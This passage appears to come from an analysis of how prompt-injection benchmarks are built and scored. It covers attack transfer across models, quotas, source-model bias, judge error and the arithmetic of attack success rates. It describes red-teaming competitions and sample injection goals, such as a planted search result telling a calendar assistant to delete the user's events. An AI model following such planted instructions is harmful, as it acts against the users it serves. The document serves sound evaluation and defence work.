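Reruns on other models show which attacks transfer. The transfer rate is the share of attacks made against a source model that also succeed on a target model, and a transfer matrix lists this rate for every pair of models. These are some of the results that Dziemian and colleagues obtained:

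| Source model | Transfer to Claude Opus 4.5 | Transfer to other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 12% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that broke robust models usually worked on weak ones too, but the reverse was rare. ART showed the same pattern, and attacks on o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet transferred especially well. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* suggests using transfer as a proxy for an attack's strength. Dziemian and colleagues think attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions.

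That may be right, but there are at least two other explanations for the high transfer rates from Opus. First, only 44 stored attacks broke Opus, and participants broke it in just 13 of the 37 main scenarios, which may be easy to attack on any model. Comparing attacks from different source models within the same scenario would help separate strong attacks from easy scenarios. Second, participants may have reused templates that they had perfected on weaker models before trying them on Opus.

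The b3 data is cleaner in this respect because the game assigned each player to one model at random and kept them on it, so players could not easily reuse an attack on another model. They could get a new assignment only by clearing their browser cache or switching devices.

Selecting attacks that transfer between models produces a small set of strong attacks that takes little compute to run and is useful for comparing models. However, the set misses weaknesses found in only one model. Suppose one attack works half the time on eight of ten models, and another works every time on one model and never on the rest. Their average success rates are 40% and 10%. Selecting by highest average favors the first attack, even though the second is the more urgent problem for the company whose model it breaks.

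This could easily happen with the IPI Arena data. Gemini 2.5 Pro was particularly weak in scenarios where the agent operates a screen. Its ASR was 16.2% there, compared with 8.9% in scenarios with general tools. An attack from a screen scenario could transfer to at most nine other models, since three of the thirteen could not process images. Ranking attacks by the number of models they break would push these attacks down the list for a reason unrelated to their strength.

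Bazinska and colleagues also tried selecting one attack per model for each application and defence level. This also gives 210 attacks, and most of the ranking stayed the same. A builder can therefore keep some attacks specific to each model without changing the comparison much. I would include both kinds in a benchmark and report their results separately.

### Quotas

Without a limit, most of the attacks in the test set would come from the models that were easiest to attack. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro made up about 19% of the IPI Arena's successes and attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 made up less than 1%, a ratio of nearly 30 to 1. The limit of nine attacks per model and scenario reduced the ratio to about 8 to 1, with 344 attacks on Gemini and 44 on Opus. Gemini came close to the maximum of 369, but Opus had too few successful attacks against it to reach that number.

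The benchmark consists mainly of attacks that beat weaker models. Only 337 of the 2,679 attacks, or 13%, were collected against the three Claude models. A robust model may get a low score largely because most of the attacks never worked on a comparably robust model.

ART is much more balanced. The organisers selected up to 5 attacks for each pairing of 22 models and 44 scenarios, giving 4,700 attacks out of a maximum of 4,840. Nearly every pairing must have reached the limit, so the set has a similar number of attacks from each source model. This was possible because participants had broken every model in every scenario, usually many times. As models improve, it will be harder to build a balanced set this way.

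A lower quota would make the IPI Arena set more even, but it would throw away hundreds of usable attacks. Testers can instead keep all the attacks, calculate a separate success rate for each source model's attacks, and average the 13 rates. The 44 attacks on Opus would then make up a thirteenth of the score instead of a sixtieth. However, a few unusual attacks could noticeably change the result.

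### Source-model bias

Adversarial NLI showed that a model does worse on examples people wrote to fool that particular model. Participants in a competition can't write attacks against models released after it ends, so the test is easier for those models.

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) criticised building tests from examples that fool a current model. A new model can do well on such a test by making fewer mistakes than the old model or merely by making different ones, which the test doesn't include. They also objected that these tests leave out whatever the old model handled well.

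The second objection applies to security too, even though people there want to study failures. A new model could fall for a crude attack that every model in the competition resisted, and a benchmark made only from successful attacks wouldn't include it.

Kiela and colleagues, who built Dynabench, accepted that nobody can account for models that do not exist yet, but considered a varied group of reasonably good models an acceptable approximation. ART, with 22 source models, is closer to such a group than Adversarial NLI, where each round targeted one type of model. The approximation is weaker for a new model that is much more robust than all the source models, or that fails in a different way.

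Suppose people attacked models X, Y and Z in a competition, 100 attacks on each model were stored, and model N came out later.

| Source of the attacks | Succeed on X | Succeed on Y | Succeed on N |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (100 attacks) | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Y (100 attacks) | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Z (100 attacks) | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| All 300 | 33% | 40% | 20% |

N looks considerably safer than X only because the test set includes attacks that people wrote against X. Without them, 40 of the remaining 200 attacks (20%) succeed against X, and the same number succeed against N. Without the attacks written against Y, 30% succeed against Y and 20% against N, so half of the gap between Y and N remains.

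To compare X with Y, a tester has to remove the attacks on either model from both scores, which leaves only the 100 attacks from Z. If each score leaves out only the attacks on that model, X is scored partly on attacks on Y, and Y partly on attacks on X, and one set of attacks may be stronger than the other.

The real Gemini case is less extreme. In the IPI Arena replay, the ASR was 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% for the newcomer, Gemini 3 Pro. Of the 2,679 attacks, 344 had first succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The worst case for the comparison is that all 344 worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none worked on Gemini 3 Pro. The rates on the other 2,335 attacks would then be about 37% and 18%, and the gap would shrink from 29 percentage points to about 19.

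At most about a third of the gap can therefore come directly from Gemini 2.5 Pro's own attacks, and the true share is probably much smaller, since many of those attacks would have failed on a second run. Gemini 3 Pro does resist this collection better. However, the calculation may miss some attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro, because attackers reused templates and the same text may also appear in the benchmark under another model's name. A more careful test would remove every family of near duplicates that includes an attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

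The calculation also can't account for attacks people would have found if they had attacked Gemini 3 Pro directly. The Opus results give some idea of how much this can matter. About 67 of the stored attacks succeeded on Opus, and at least 22 of those were developed against it. Without the attacks developed against it, Opus's score falls from 2.5% to 1.7% or less. An equally robust model released after the competition would get the lower score because nobody had attacked it directly.

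Bazinska and colleagues checked b3 for this bias by leaving out each model's own attacks, and the ranking did not change. This is only partly reassuring, because every b3 attack had to do well on average across seven models, so a model's own attacks are not very different from the rest. The selection may still favour models outside those seven, because nobody chose attacks for how well they worked on those other models.

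The check also probably covered only the seven models from the game, although the benchmark ranks 34. In two related checks, Bazinska and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 and 0.57 between rankings, and report that about 97% and 90% of random rankings would do worse. Those percentages fit a ranking of seven models. With 34 models, a correlation of 0.57 would almost never happen by chance. If the bias check used the same seven models, it could not show whether the test is easier for models that were not in the game.

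They also found that the seven models scored about the same on average as the models that players never attacked. But the second group includes both newer, more robust models and weak ones, so the averages could match even if not being attacked gave those models an advantage.

### Checking coverage

A large collection of attacks can still contain only a few kinds. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies prompt injections along nine dimensions, each with two categories. The dimensions include whether the user can see the injected text, whether the attack activates only under some condition, and whether it tries to change the agent's long-term memory.

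Chang and colleagues examined nine benchmarks, including the IPI Arena and LLMail-Inject. Pairing categories from two different dimensions gives 144 possible combinations, and 19 of them appeared in none of the benchmarks. Of those 19, 15 were among the 36 combinations in which both categories were the less common or more demanding ones. Although LLMail-Inject is large, they classified it by its four scenarios because these determine what the attacker wants.

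For the IPI Arena, they appear to have classified 95 attacks, the number that Gray Swan released publicly. Those attacks succeeded against Qwen3 VL but not against any closed model, so the results may not hold for the other 2,584 attacks.

Chang and colleagues also showed how poor coverage can make a model look secure. They ran 40 cases from AgentDojo, an older benchmark of simulated office and consumer tasks, on GPT-5.6-Luna, and none of the attacks succeeded. They then had a language model rewrite the cases so that each attack was conditional, related to the user's task, and aimed at changing content instead of triggering a new action. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded. The rewriting could also change the user's task, so the type of attack may not explain the whole difference, and 40 cases is a small sample. Still, the original 0% success rate was clearly weak evidence of how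 well the model would resist attacks like the rewritten ones.

After applying quotas, a builder should count the remaining attacks by properties such as scenario, source model and type of agent to find gaps. Some gaps are easy to fill, for example by encoding existing attacks so that a person can't read them directly. Others require new scenarios. The IPI Arena, for example, would need new scenarios to cover attacks that build up over several exchanges.

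### Holding attacks back

Builders usually keep their strongest attacks private to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training on them. Bazinska and colleagues removed the best attacks from the public version of b3, and the 95 public IPI Arena attacks all failed on every closed model in the competition. Withholding attacks is sensible, but it makes the public ones a poor guide to the private ones. A new model that resists all 95 has only done what those closed models could already do.

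To find out whether developers have trained on the known attacks, a benchmark builder needs a hidden set that resembles the public one. The simplest way to make one is to divide the attacks at random, keeping each family of near duplicates together so that the public half doesn't contain rewordings of hidden attacks. If a model's attack success rate (ASR) is 20% on both halves, and its successor's is 5% on the public half and 18% on the hidden half, most of the improvement is specific to the published texts.

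## Calculating an attack success rate

The same results can produce several correct attack success rates (ASRs), depending on what the tester divides the successes by. In the ART competition, about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an average of 12.7%, because it divides by user sessions, which must be far fewer than attempts. Participants broke every model in every scenario, so the rate over scenarios is 100%. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on Gray Swan's competitions, gave both a 100% success rate and one violation in every 25 chats.

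### Choosing the total

The IPI Arena results allow at least as many choices.

| Total | Size of the total | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 | About 12,000 | About 60 | 0.5% |
| Stored attacks replayed on Opus 4.5 | 2,679 | About 67 | 2.5% |
| Scenarios people tried on Opus 4.5 | 37 | 13 | 35.1% |
| Attempts on all 13 models | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% |
| Attempts on all models that participants submitted for a verdict | 67,634 | 8,648 | 12.8% |

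The 12.8% in the last row is a rate per submitted attempt and ART's 12.7% is a rate per session, so it is a coincidence that they are so close. People usually submitted an attempt because they thought it had worked, whereas an ART session could be a beginner's first hour.

The best measure depends on the attacker. Someone who sends one hostile email to 10,000 strangers cares about the rate per attempt, because it determines the number of victims. Someone with a single target and plenty of time needs only one success, and so cares more about the share of scenarios that eventually break. That share is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Participants made about 320 attempts per scenario on Opus 4.5, and with only ten per scenario they would have broken far fewer than 13 scenarios. The rate over stored attacks is useful for comparing models, but its value depends heavily on how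 the builder chose the attacks.

Participants also chose which scenarios to attack, which affects any rate that pools all attempts. Suppose 20% of attempts against a model succeed in one scenario and 1% in another. If people make 900 attempts on the first and 100 on the second, the pooled rate is 18.1%. If they do the reverse, it is 2.9%. Averaging the two scenarios' rates gives 10.5% either way. In the IPI Arena, the ASR was 4.8% in scenarios with general tools, 3.1% in those where the agent operates a screen, and 2.5% in coding. The plain average of these is 3.5%, close to the pooled 3.2%, so uneven effort across the three settings had little effect on the overall rate. It could still distort the rate for a single model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was much weaker in the screen scenarios than elsewhere.

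Averages over scenarios can mislead when some models skip some scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues report that DeepSeek V3.1 was broken in all 37 scenarios, but it faced only the 29 without a screen, so the 100% rate must refer to those. In the replay, four models without image support faced 2,449 attacks instead of 2,679. A fair comparison with Gemini or Opus would exclude the other 230 attacks from every model's score.

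Anthropic tests its Chrome extension with an automated attacker that plants instructions in web pages. Models take different routes through a site, so Anthropic divides the number of successful attacks by the number each model encountered. If the attacker plants 100 instructions and a model reads 40 and follows 4, the rate is 10% of those encountered and 4% of those planted. The 10% is the better measure of how well the model resists the instructions it reads. The 4% is closer to the user's risk, but it can also be low because the model failed to reach the pages containing the instructions.

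### ASR at k

Real attackers can often try again, so many evaluations report ASR at k, the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. On a static benchmark, the tester draws the k attempts from a fixed set.

Suppose a scenario has n stored attacks and c of them work on the model. A tester who picks k attacks at random gets no success only if all k come from the n − c attacks that fail. Write C(n, k) for the number of different groups of k that one can choose from n. Then C(n − c, k) of those groups contain only failures, and the chance of at least one success is

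1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The tester calculates this chance for each scenario and averages the results. If fewer than k attacks fail, every draw includes a success, so the chance is 100%.

If a scenario has 100 stored attacks, 5 of which work, and 10 are drawn at random, the first pick fails with probability 95/100. If it fails, the second fails with probability 94/99, and so on down to 86/91 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives a 58.4% chance that all ten fail, so the ASR at 10 for this scenario is 41.6%.

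A tester could instead run ten attacks and record whether any of them worked. That takes a tenth of the computation, but the result for the scenario is either 0% or 100%, depending on which ten were chosen. Running all 100 and applying the formula gives the average over every possible choice of ten. It also gives the ASR at any other k up to 100 without running more attacks.

The formula counts each stored attack as either a success or a failure, but the same attack can work on one run and fail on the next. Replaying the whole set a few times and averaging the results corrects for most of this variation.

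When k is close to n, the score depends mostly on whether any attack in the set works. ART has 107 stored attacks per scenario on average. If only one of the 107 works on a model, a draw of 100 includes it 93% of the time, so the scenario scores almost the same as one with fifty working attacks.

One has to calculate the ASR at k for each scenario before averaging, because benchmarks with the same overall success rate can have very different ASRs at k. In each row of this invented example, a benchmark has 20 scenarios with 100 stored attacks each, and 5% of all the attacks work.

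| Where the working attacks are | ASR at 1 | ASR at 10 | ASR at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in every scenario | 5% | 41.6% | 100% |
| 10 in half of the scenarios, none in the rest | 5% | 33.5% | 50% |
| 100 in one scenario, none in the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

### Why single-attempt rates don't scale up

Calculating the ASR at k as 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the average single-attempt rate, assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attempts are independent. For all three rows of the table above, this formula predicts an ASR at 10 of 40.1%, which is close for the first row, too high for the second and far too high for the third. When some scenarios are easier to break than others, many of the successes fall in scenarios that the attacker has already broken, where they don't raise the score.

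Published results for Claude Opus 4.5 on ART show the problem. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) transcribes the chart from Anthropic's launch announcement. The chart covers five models with extended reasoning switched on. The shortcut columns use each model's ASR at 1.

| Model | ASR at 1 | ASR at 10 | Shortcut at 10 | ASR at 100 | Shortcut at 100 |
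|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38.2% | 63.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53.1% | 72.4% | 99.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58.0% | 85.6% | Over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74.0% | 87.8% | Over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 73.7% | 92.0% | Over 99.9% |

The shortcut gives too high an estimate for every model. For Opus, it predicts that almost no scenario would survive 100 attempts, but more than a third did.

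Differences between scenarios are enough to explain the Opus figures. Suppose that each attack works 7.5% of the time in 63% of the scenarios and never works in the rest. The ASR would then be 4.7% at 1, 34.1% at 10 and 63.0% at 100, nearly the same as the reported results. The real scenarios surely don't fall into two such uniform groups. The same calculation gives Gemini 3 Pro an ASR at 10 of about 71%, ten points above the reported figure, so the success rate must also vary among the scenarios where attacks on Gemini can work.

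The shortcut also fails in reverse. Applying it to Opus's ASR at 100 of 63% gives a single-attempt success rate of 1%, but the actual rate is almost five times higher.

It is less clear which ART test these numbers come from. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 has two ART charts, one for indirect injections only and one that adds direct injections and jailbreaks. The launch chart's title refers to "prompt-injection style attacks", which could describe either, though the loose wording perhaps fits the combined test better. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes the figures to a Gray Swan benchmark and explains prompt injection as hidden instructions, so a reader could take 4.7% for an indirect-only rate. It is safer to call 4.7% an ART rate without specifying which test. The difference matters because Anthropic reports that all success rates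 rose when Gray Swan added the direct attacks.

Press accounts can also obscure that 63% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 100 attacks worked. On average, fewer than five of the 100 worked. ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* said that simulated attackers who used 100 attacks "saw a success rate of 63%", which sounds as if 63 of them worked. Willison was clearer when he wrote that single attempts work about one time in twenty and that ten attempts raise the attacker's chances to a third. Even so, these aren't typical attempts, because Gray Swan drew the attacks from a subset that had already transferred unusually well between models.

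The choice of k can change how large the difference between two models looks. GPT-5.1's ASR is 2.7 times that of Opus at k = 1 but only 1.4 times at k = 100, since no rate can exceed 100%. The difference at k = 100 looks larger when we count the scenarios in which all 100 attempts fail, because Opus has three times as many (37%) as GPT-5.1 (12%). The choice of k can also change the models' order. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro are practically tied at k = 1, but Gemini is four percentage points worse at k = 100.

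The shortcut's error is smaller at very low rates. On the newer 28-scenario benchmark, Schneier quotes an ASR for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% at k = 1 and 2.0% at k = 15, and for its predecessor Opus 4.8 of 0.5% and 5.5%. The Decoder gives the same values at k = 15. The shortcut predicts 3.0% and 7.2%, which is slightly too high even allowing for rounding. Since 2.0% of 28 scenarios is about half a scenario, the figure must be an average over many draws or runs, not a simple count of broken scenarios.

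### Repeating one attack

So far k has meant k different attacks, but a tester can also send the same text k times and rely on the randomness in the model's output. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study of jailbreaks, sending them unaltered to Llama 2 7B, an old Meta model. In the earlier study, one try per request had succeeded 31% of the time. With 50 tries per request and the randomness turned up, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study had reached 88%, and many of the others stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but much of the apparent success of those methods may have come from the number of tries.

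In a second experiment, the researchers varied the randomness on another set of 100 requests. The ASR at 1 stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, while the ASR at 49 kept rising. With more randomness, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, but others went from practically no chance to a small one. A small chance hardly affects the average for one try, but over 49 tries it often produces a success. Two configurations of one model can therefore have the same ASR at 1 and very different ASRs at 49.

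A prompt injection benchmark should compare sending k different stored attacks with sending the best stored attack k times. If the results are similar, the variety in the collection adds little for that model, because an attacker could do about as well by sending the same email repeatedly.

### When the attacker adapts

The formula for ASR at k assumes that the tester could have drawn the attacks in any order. This assumption fails for an adaptive attacker, whose tenth attempt depends on what happened in the first nine. For such an attacker, the tester has to run the whole sequence and record which attempt first succeeds. The tester should preferably do this several times per scenario, because the result may differ between runs.

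Anthropic used Shade, an automated adaptive attacker made by Gray Swan, to test Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. Without extended reasoning, the ASR was 0.7% for one attempt and 17.5% within 200 attempts. The shortcut would have predicted 75%, so an attacker that learns as it goes can still fail in most scenarios. Ten stored ART attacks broke Opus in 33.6% of scenarios, but this doesn't show that Shade is weaker, because the scenarios and goals were different and ART may include direct attacks.

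In Anthropic's tests of agents that operate a screen, all the attack success rates (ASRs) for 200 attempts are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were 14 scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 had an ASR of 85.7% without additional safeguards and 92.9% with them. These rates would be 12 and 13 scenarios out of 14, so the apparent increase with safeguards comes from a single scenario.

Anthropic reports a 0.71% success rate at "1 attempt" for Opus without extended reasoning. One try in each of 14 scenarios could only give 0%, 7.1%, 14.3% and so on, so this figure must be an average over many attempts, possibly including attempts that Shade had already refined. It may therefore not be the chance that a newcomer succeeds on the first try.

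### When the judge is wrong

All of these calculations assume that the judge's verdicts are correct, but a judge can miss real successes or count real failures as successes. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes it identifies, and its false-positive rate is the share of real failures it counts as successes.

False positives matter most when attacks rarely work. Suppose the true ASR is 0.5%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Of 100,000 attempts, 500 succeed, and the judge detects 450 of them. It also counts 995 of the 99,500 failures as successes. The measured ASR is 1,445 in 100,000, or about 1.4%, and 69% of the counted successes are false.

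In general, if a is the true ASR, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, the expected measured rate m is

m = s × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give this equation for a single attempt per goal. Solving it for the true rate gives the correction

a = (m − f) / (s − f)

With the numbers above, (1.445% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.5%, as it should be.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of s and f. If the true false-positive rate is 1% but the tester estimates it at 0.8%, the corrected ASR is 0.72%. An estimate of 1.2% gives 0.28%, and an estimate of 1.5% gives a negative ASR. Estimating the false-positive rate to within 0.2 points would require checking roughly 9,500 failures by hand. It is usually less work to check all the counted successes. In the example, that means reading 1,445 transcripts and keeping the 450 real successes, which gives an ASR of 0.45%. This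 misses only the real successes that the judge marked as failures, and checking a sample of the failures can show whether there are many of those.

False positives distort ASR at k more as k grows, because a single one is enough to count a scenario as broken. If no attack ever breaks a model, but the judge makes independent false-positive errors on 1% of attempts, the measured ASR would be 1% at k = 1, 9.6% at k = 10 and 63.4% at k = 100. The last figure matches the ASR at 100 of Opus 4.5 on ART. Random errors can't be the main explanation for the Opus results, which are far above 1% and 9.6% at the smaller values of k. But a published ASR at 100 on its own would not distinguish Opus from a perfectly secure model tested with a judge that has a 1% false-positive rate. The correction formula applies to single attempts, so the tester has to correct the verdicts before calculating ASR at k.

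The measured rate puts a limit on the false-positive rate. A false-positive rate of 1% across all 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 in the IPI Arena would have produced about 120 false successes, but only 60 successes were recorded. The false-positive rate in that competition must therefore have been about 0.5% or lower. This is plausible, since participants submitted only a quarter of their attempts for a verdict and a program checked the harmful action in nearly all scenarios. This limit doesn't prove that the 60 successes were real. At least half of the stored successes worked again in the replay, which is encouraging, although a judge can make the same mistake twice.

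A judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate can also differ between models, which is worse for comparisons than a high error rate shared by all. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example with two systems that attackers really break 50% of the time. The judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each, so checking its overall accuracy would not reveal a problem. But the measured ASRs are 46% and 60%, because the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second.

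Chouldechova and colleagues also cite real cases. Researchers who tested Claude 2.1 noticed that their judges often mistook one of its safe behaviours for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. Others have found that language models used as judges favour their own outputs. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack method, and note that jailbreaking studies rarely do this.

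Anthropic grades its browser test with Claude Haiku 4.5. It calls the result a conservative estimate of robustness because the grader may produce false positives but rarely misses a successful attack. That is fair for a single model, since false positives make it look less secure than it is, but they can also hide differences between models. Suppose two models have true ASRs of 0.5% and 0.1%, and the grader finds every real success but has a false-positive rate of 1%. The measured ASRs are about 1.5% and 1.1%, so a fivefold difference shrinks to a factor of about 1.4.

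### Comparing two rates

Two ASRs are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. Chouldechova and colleagues found a jailbreaking study that compared success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another, although the two rates measured quite different quantities. The first method succeeded on a request if any of 392 responses did, while the second got only one response per request. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time.

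These are some pairs of figures that a reader might want to compare:

| Rates | Comparable? |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 at 2.0% and Opus 4.8 at 5.5%, both at k = 15 on the 28-scenario benchmark | Yes, for those attacks, if the judge treats both models alike |
| Opus 4.5 at 4.7% on ART and 0.5% in the IPI Arena | No. ART used selected attacks and extended reasoning; the IPI Arena counted every attempt and switched extended reasoning off |
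| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 in the IPI Arena replay | Only after removing the screen attacks that DeepSeek could not run |
| Opus 4.5 on ART at k = 100 and under Shade at 200 attempts | No. One set of attacks is fixed, and the other adapts to the model |

A model's name isn't enough to identify the system tested. In Anthropic's screen tests without additional safeguards, Shade broke Opus 4.5 within 200 attempts in 28.6% of scenarios when extended reasoning was off, and in none when it was on. Anyone who compares Opus 4.5 with a competitor has to say whether extended reasoning was on.

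Figures from different companies are even harder to compare. In a 2026 comparison of safety documents for several models, VentureBeat found that Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 with ART, Shade and an internal browser test with 129 environments, while OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 with an internal test of connectors. In an earlier comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published attack success rates for Opus 4.6 at 1 to 200 attempts, ranging from 0% to 78.6% depending on where the agent worked. OpenAI gave only benchmark scores for GPT-5.2, and Google gave only relative improvements for Gemini 3. Relative improvements are especially uninformative because halving the ASR could mean going from 2% to 1% or from 80% to 40%. A company that publishes detailed rates also gives journalists more alarming numbers to quote, so the absence of such numbers isn't evidence of security.

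An attack success rate can be invalid even with a perfect judge if the attacker's goal isn't really harmful. The study that supplied the 160 requests reported success rates of 31% to 52% across models with no jailbreak, and over 80% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven, and clearly not in two. An agent benchmark can test for a similar problem by running every scenario with the attacker's text removed. If the agent still marks the deadline email as read, that scenario measures carelessness as well as prompt injection, and the rate without an attack should appear next to the rate with one.

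Testers can fix many of these mismatches later if they keep the result of each attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the ASR ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code, and they had to run new experiments because the existing records weren't detailed enough. A static benchmark needs only a small record. The IPI Arena replay on 15 models produced about 39,000 verdicts. A file with the scenario, source model, target model and verdict for each would let anyone average over scenarios, leave out a model's own attacks or calculate the ASR at a different k, without revealing any attack text.

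## Why attack success rates come out near 100%

On ART, with one stored attack per scenario, the 19 models tested in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* violated their policies in 20% to 60% of scenarios. It took ten attacks per scenario to bring most of them close to 100%. The paper's published abstract reports attack success rates (ASRs) near 100% for all tested agents but not the number of attempts, so a reader could easily conclude that almost every attack works.

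The researchers tested every publicly available competition model, plus some that participants had never attacked, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini. They set randomness to zero on every model that had such a setting, so repeating an attack would mostly have given the same result. They used o4-mini as the judge, although it was also being tested.

Several features of this design push the rate towards 100%. A tester can measure the effect of most of them separately, either by recalculating from the same verdicts or by rerunning the attacks. Reruns are cheap. The researchers put the cost of running the models for their transfer experiments at around $1,000.

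### Many attacks, one success

ART has 4,700 attacks for 44 scenarios, or about 107 each, so a test with 100 attempts per scenario uses nearly the whole pool. Suppose each stored attack has an independent 5% chance of working on a certain model. The chance that all 107 fail is 0.95^107, or about 0.4%, so at least one attack breaks the scenario 99.6% of the time. Over 44 such scenarios, a model that resists 95% of attacks still has an 83% chance of being broken in every one, which gives an attack success rate of 100%.

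The same calculation for other success rates shows how quickly the scores bunch together:

| Chance that one stored attack works | At least one of 3 works | At least one of 10 works | At least one of 107 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 65.9% |
| 2% | 5.9% | 18.3% | 88.5% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 40.1% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 48.8% | 89.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 60% | 93.6% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

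The last two rows correspond to the most and least robust models in the ART test. They are 45 points apart at three attempts, 11 points apart at ten, and indistinguishable over the whole pool. Real scores would be somewhat lower because some scenarios are harder to break than others.

To find out how much of a score comes from the number of attempts, a tester can calculate the attack success rate (ASR) for every number of attempts from 1 to 100. The tester can also list how many attacks worked in each scenario, since the ASR at 100 attempts doesn't show this.

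Stored attacks are not independent, because many are variations on the same idea. If the 107 attacks contained only 30 distinct ideas, each with a 5% chance of working, and all variations of an idea succeeded or failed together, the scenario would break 78.5% of the time instead of 99.6%. Recalculating with only one attack from each family of near duplicates would show how much the copies contribute to the success rate.

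The attack success rate also reached 100% in the competition itself, with far more attempts. According to Gray Swan, participants made 110,089 attempts on the most robust model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, and 1,613 succeeded. This averages about 2,500 attempts and 37 successes per scenario. If the successes had been spread evenly across scenarios, a model on which attempts succeeded a tenth as often would still have been broken in about 97% of them.

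Hundreds of attempts per scenario don't guarantee a success rate near 100%, however. OpenAI's o3 joined late and received only about 320 attempts per scenario, but participants broke it in all 44 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 received about the same number per scenario in the IPI Arena, and participants broke it in 13 of 37. This isn't a clean comparison of the models, because the two competitions had different scenarios and the people who attacked o3 already had weeks of practice.

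If the 60 or so successful attacks on Opus had been spread at random over the 37 scenarios, they would have broken about 80% of the scenarios instead of 35%. A model's attack success rate comes out near 100% when it has weaknesses in nearly all the scenarios, rather than severe weaknesses in a few.

### Attacks that had already worked

Participants' attempts succeeded 1.5% to 6.5% of the time, depending on the model. The stored attacks succeeded 20% to 60% of the time, roughly ten times as often. The two lists of models are not identical, but most of this difference must come from storing only successful attacks.

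To estimate roughly how much this selection raises the success rate, suppose a tester draws attempts at random from everything people tried, including the failures, and every scenario is equally hard. Ten attempts would break about 14% of scenarios on the most robust model in the competition and 49% on the weakest. With 107 attempts, those figures would rise to about 80% and 99.9%. So at ten attempts, a rate near 100% comes mostly from selection. Over the whole pool, selection matters less because that many attempts would break most scenarios even without it. Replaying a random sample of the 1.8 million attempts would measure the effect directly.

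For each model that was in the competition, the pool also contains up to five attacks per scenario that people wrote against that model. If each works again at least half the time, as Dziemian and colleagues found for several models in the IPI Arena, and the five succeed independently, they alone would break the scenario at least about 97% of the time. A result near 100% over the whole pool is therefore almost inevitable for these models.

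The result at ten attempts is much better evidence. Ten attacks drawn at random from the 107 include at least one of those five only 39% of the time, so attacks written against other models must have caused most of the breaks. None of the attacks in the pool were written against Gemini 2.5 Pro or o4-mini, but the researchers report that the attacks generalised to them too.

These new models still shared developers with models in the competition. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that models from the same developer, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. A stricter recalculation would remove every attack whose source model came from the tested model's developer and check whether the success rate at ten attempts stays near 100%.

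Attacks that work on many models raise the success rates for all of them. The ART template that succeeded in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash also succeeded in 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found a similar pattern in agents that use websites. On average, 82.5% of the tasks hijacked on GPT-5, the strongest model in that test, were also hijacked on another model, compared with 39.1% of those hijacked on DeepSeek-R1.

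A benchmark builder can measure how much shared attacks raise the success rate by removing the attack families that break the most models and recalculating. If the success rate at ten attempts barely changes, the models have many separate weaknesses. If it drops sharply, the near-100% rate depends on a few templates. That problem would be easier to fix, because developers could train against those templates or filter them out.

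### Help that a real attacker would not have

ART participants knew exactly what they had to make the agent do, and they got quick feedback. In the indirect scenarios, the organisers also placed the participant's text where the agent would read it. In one, a user asks a calendar assistant to find a local event involving exercise, and the attacker writes the description of one of the search results to try to make the assistant delete all of the user's calendar events for the year. Outside a competition, the attacker would first have to get a listing into the search results and then wait for someone with such an assistant to search for it.

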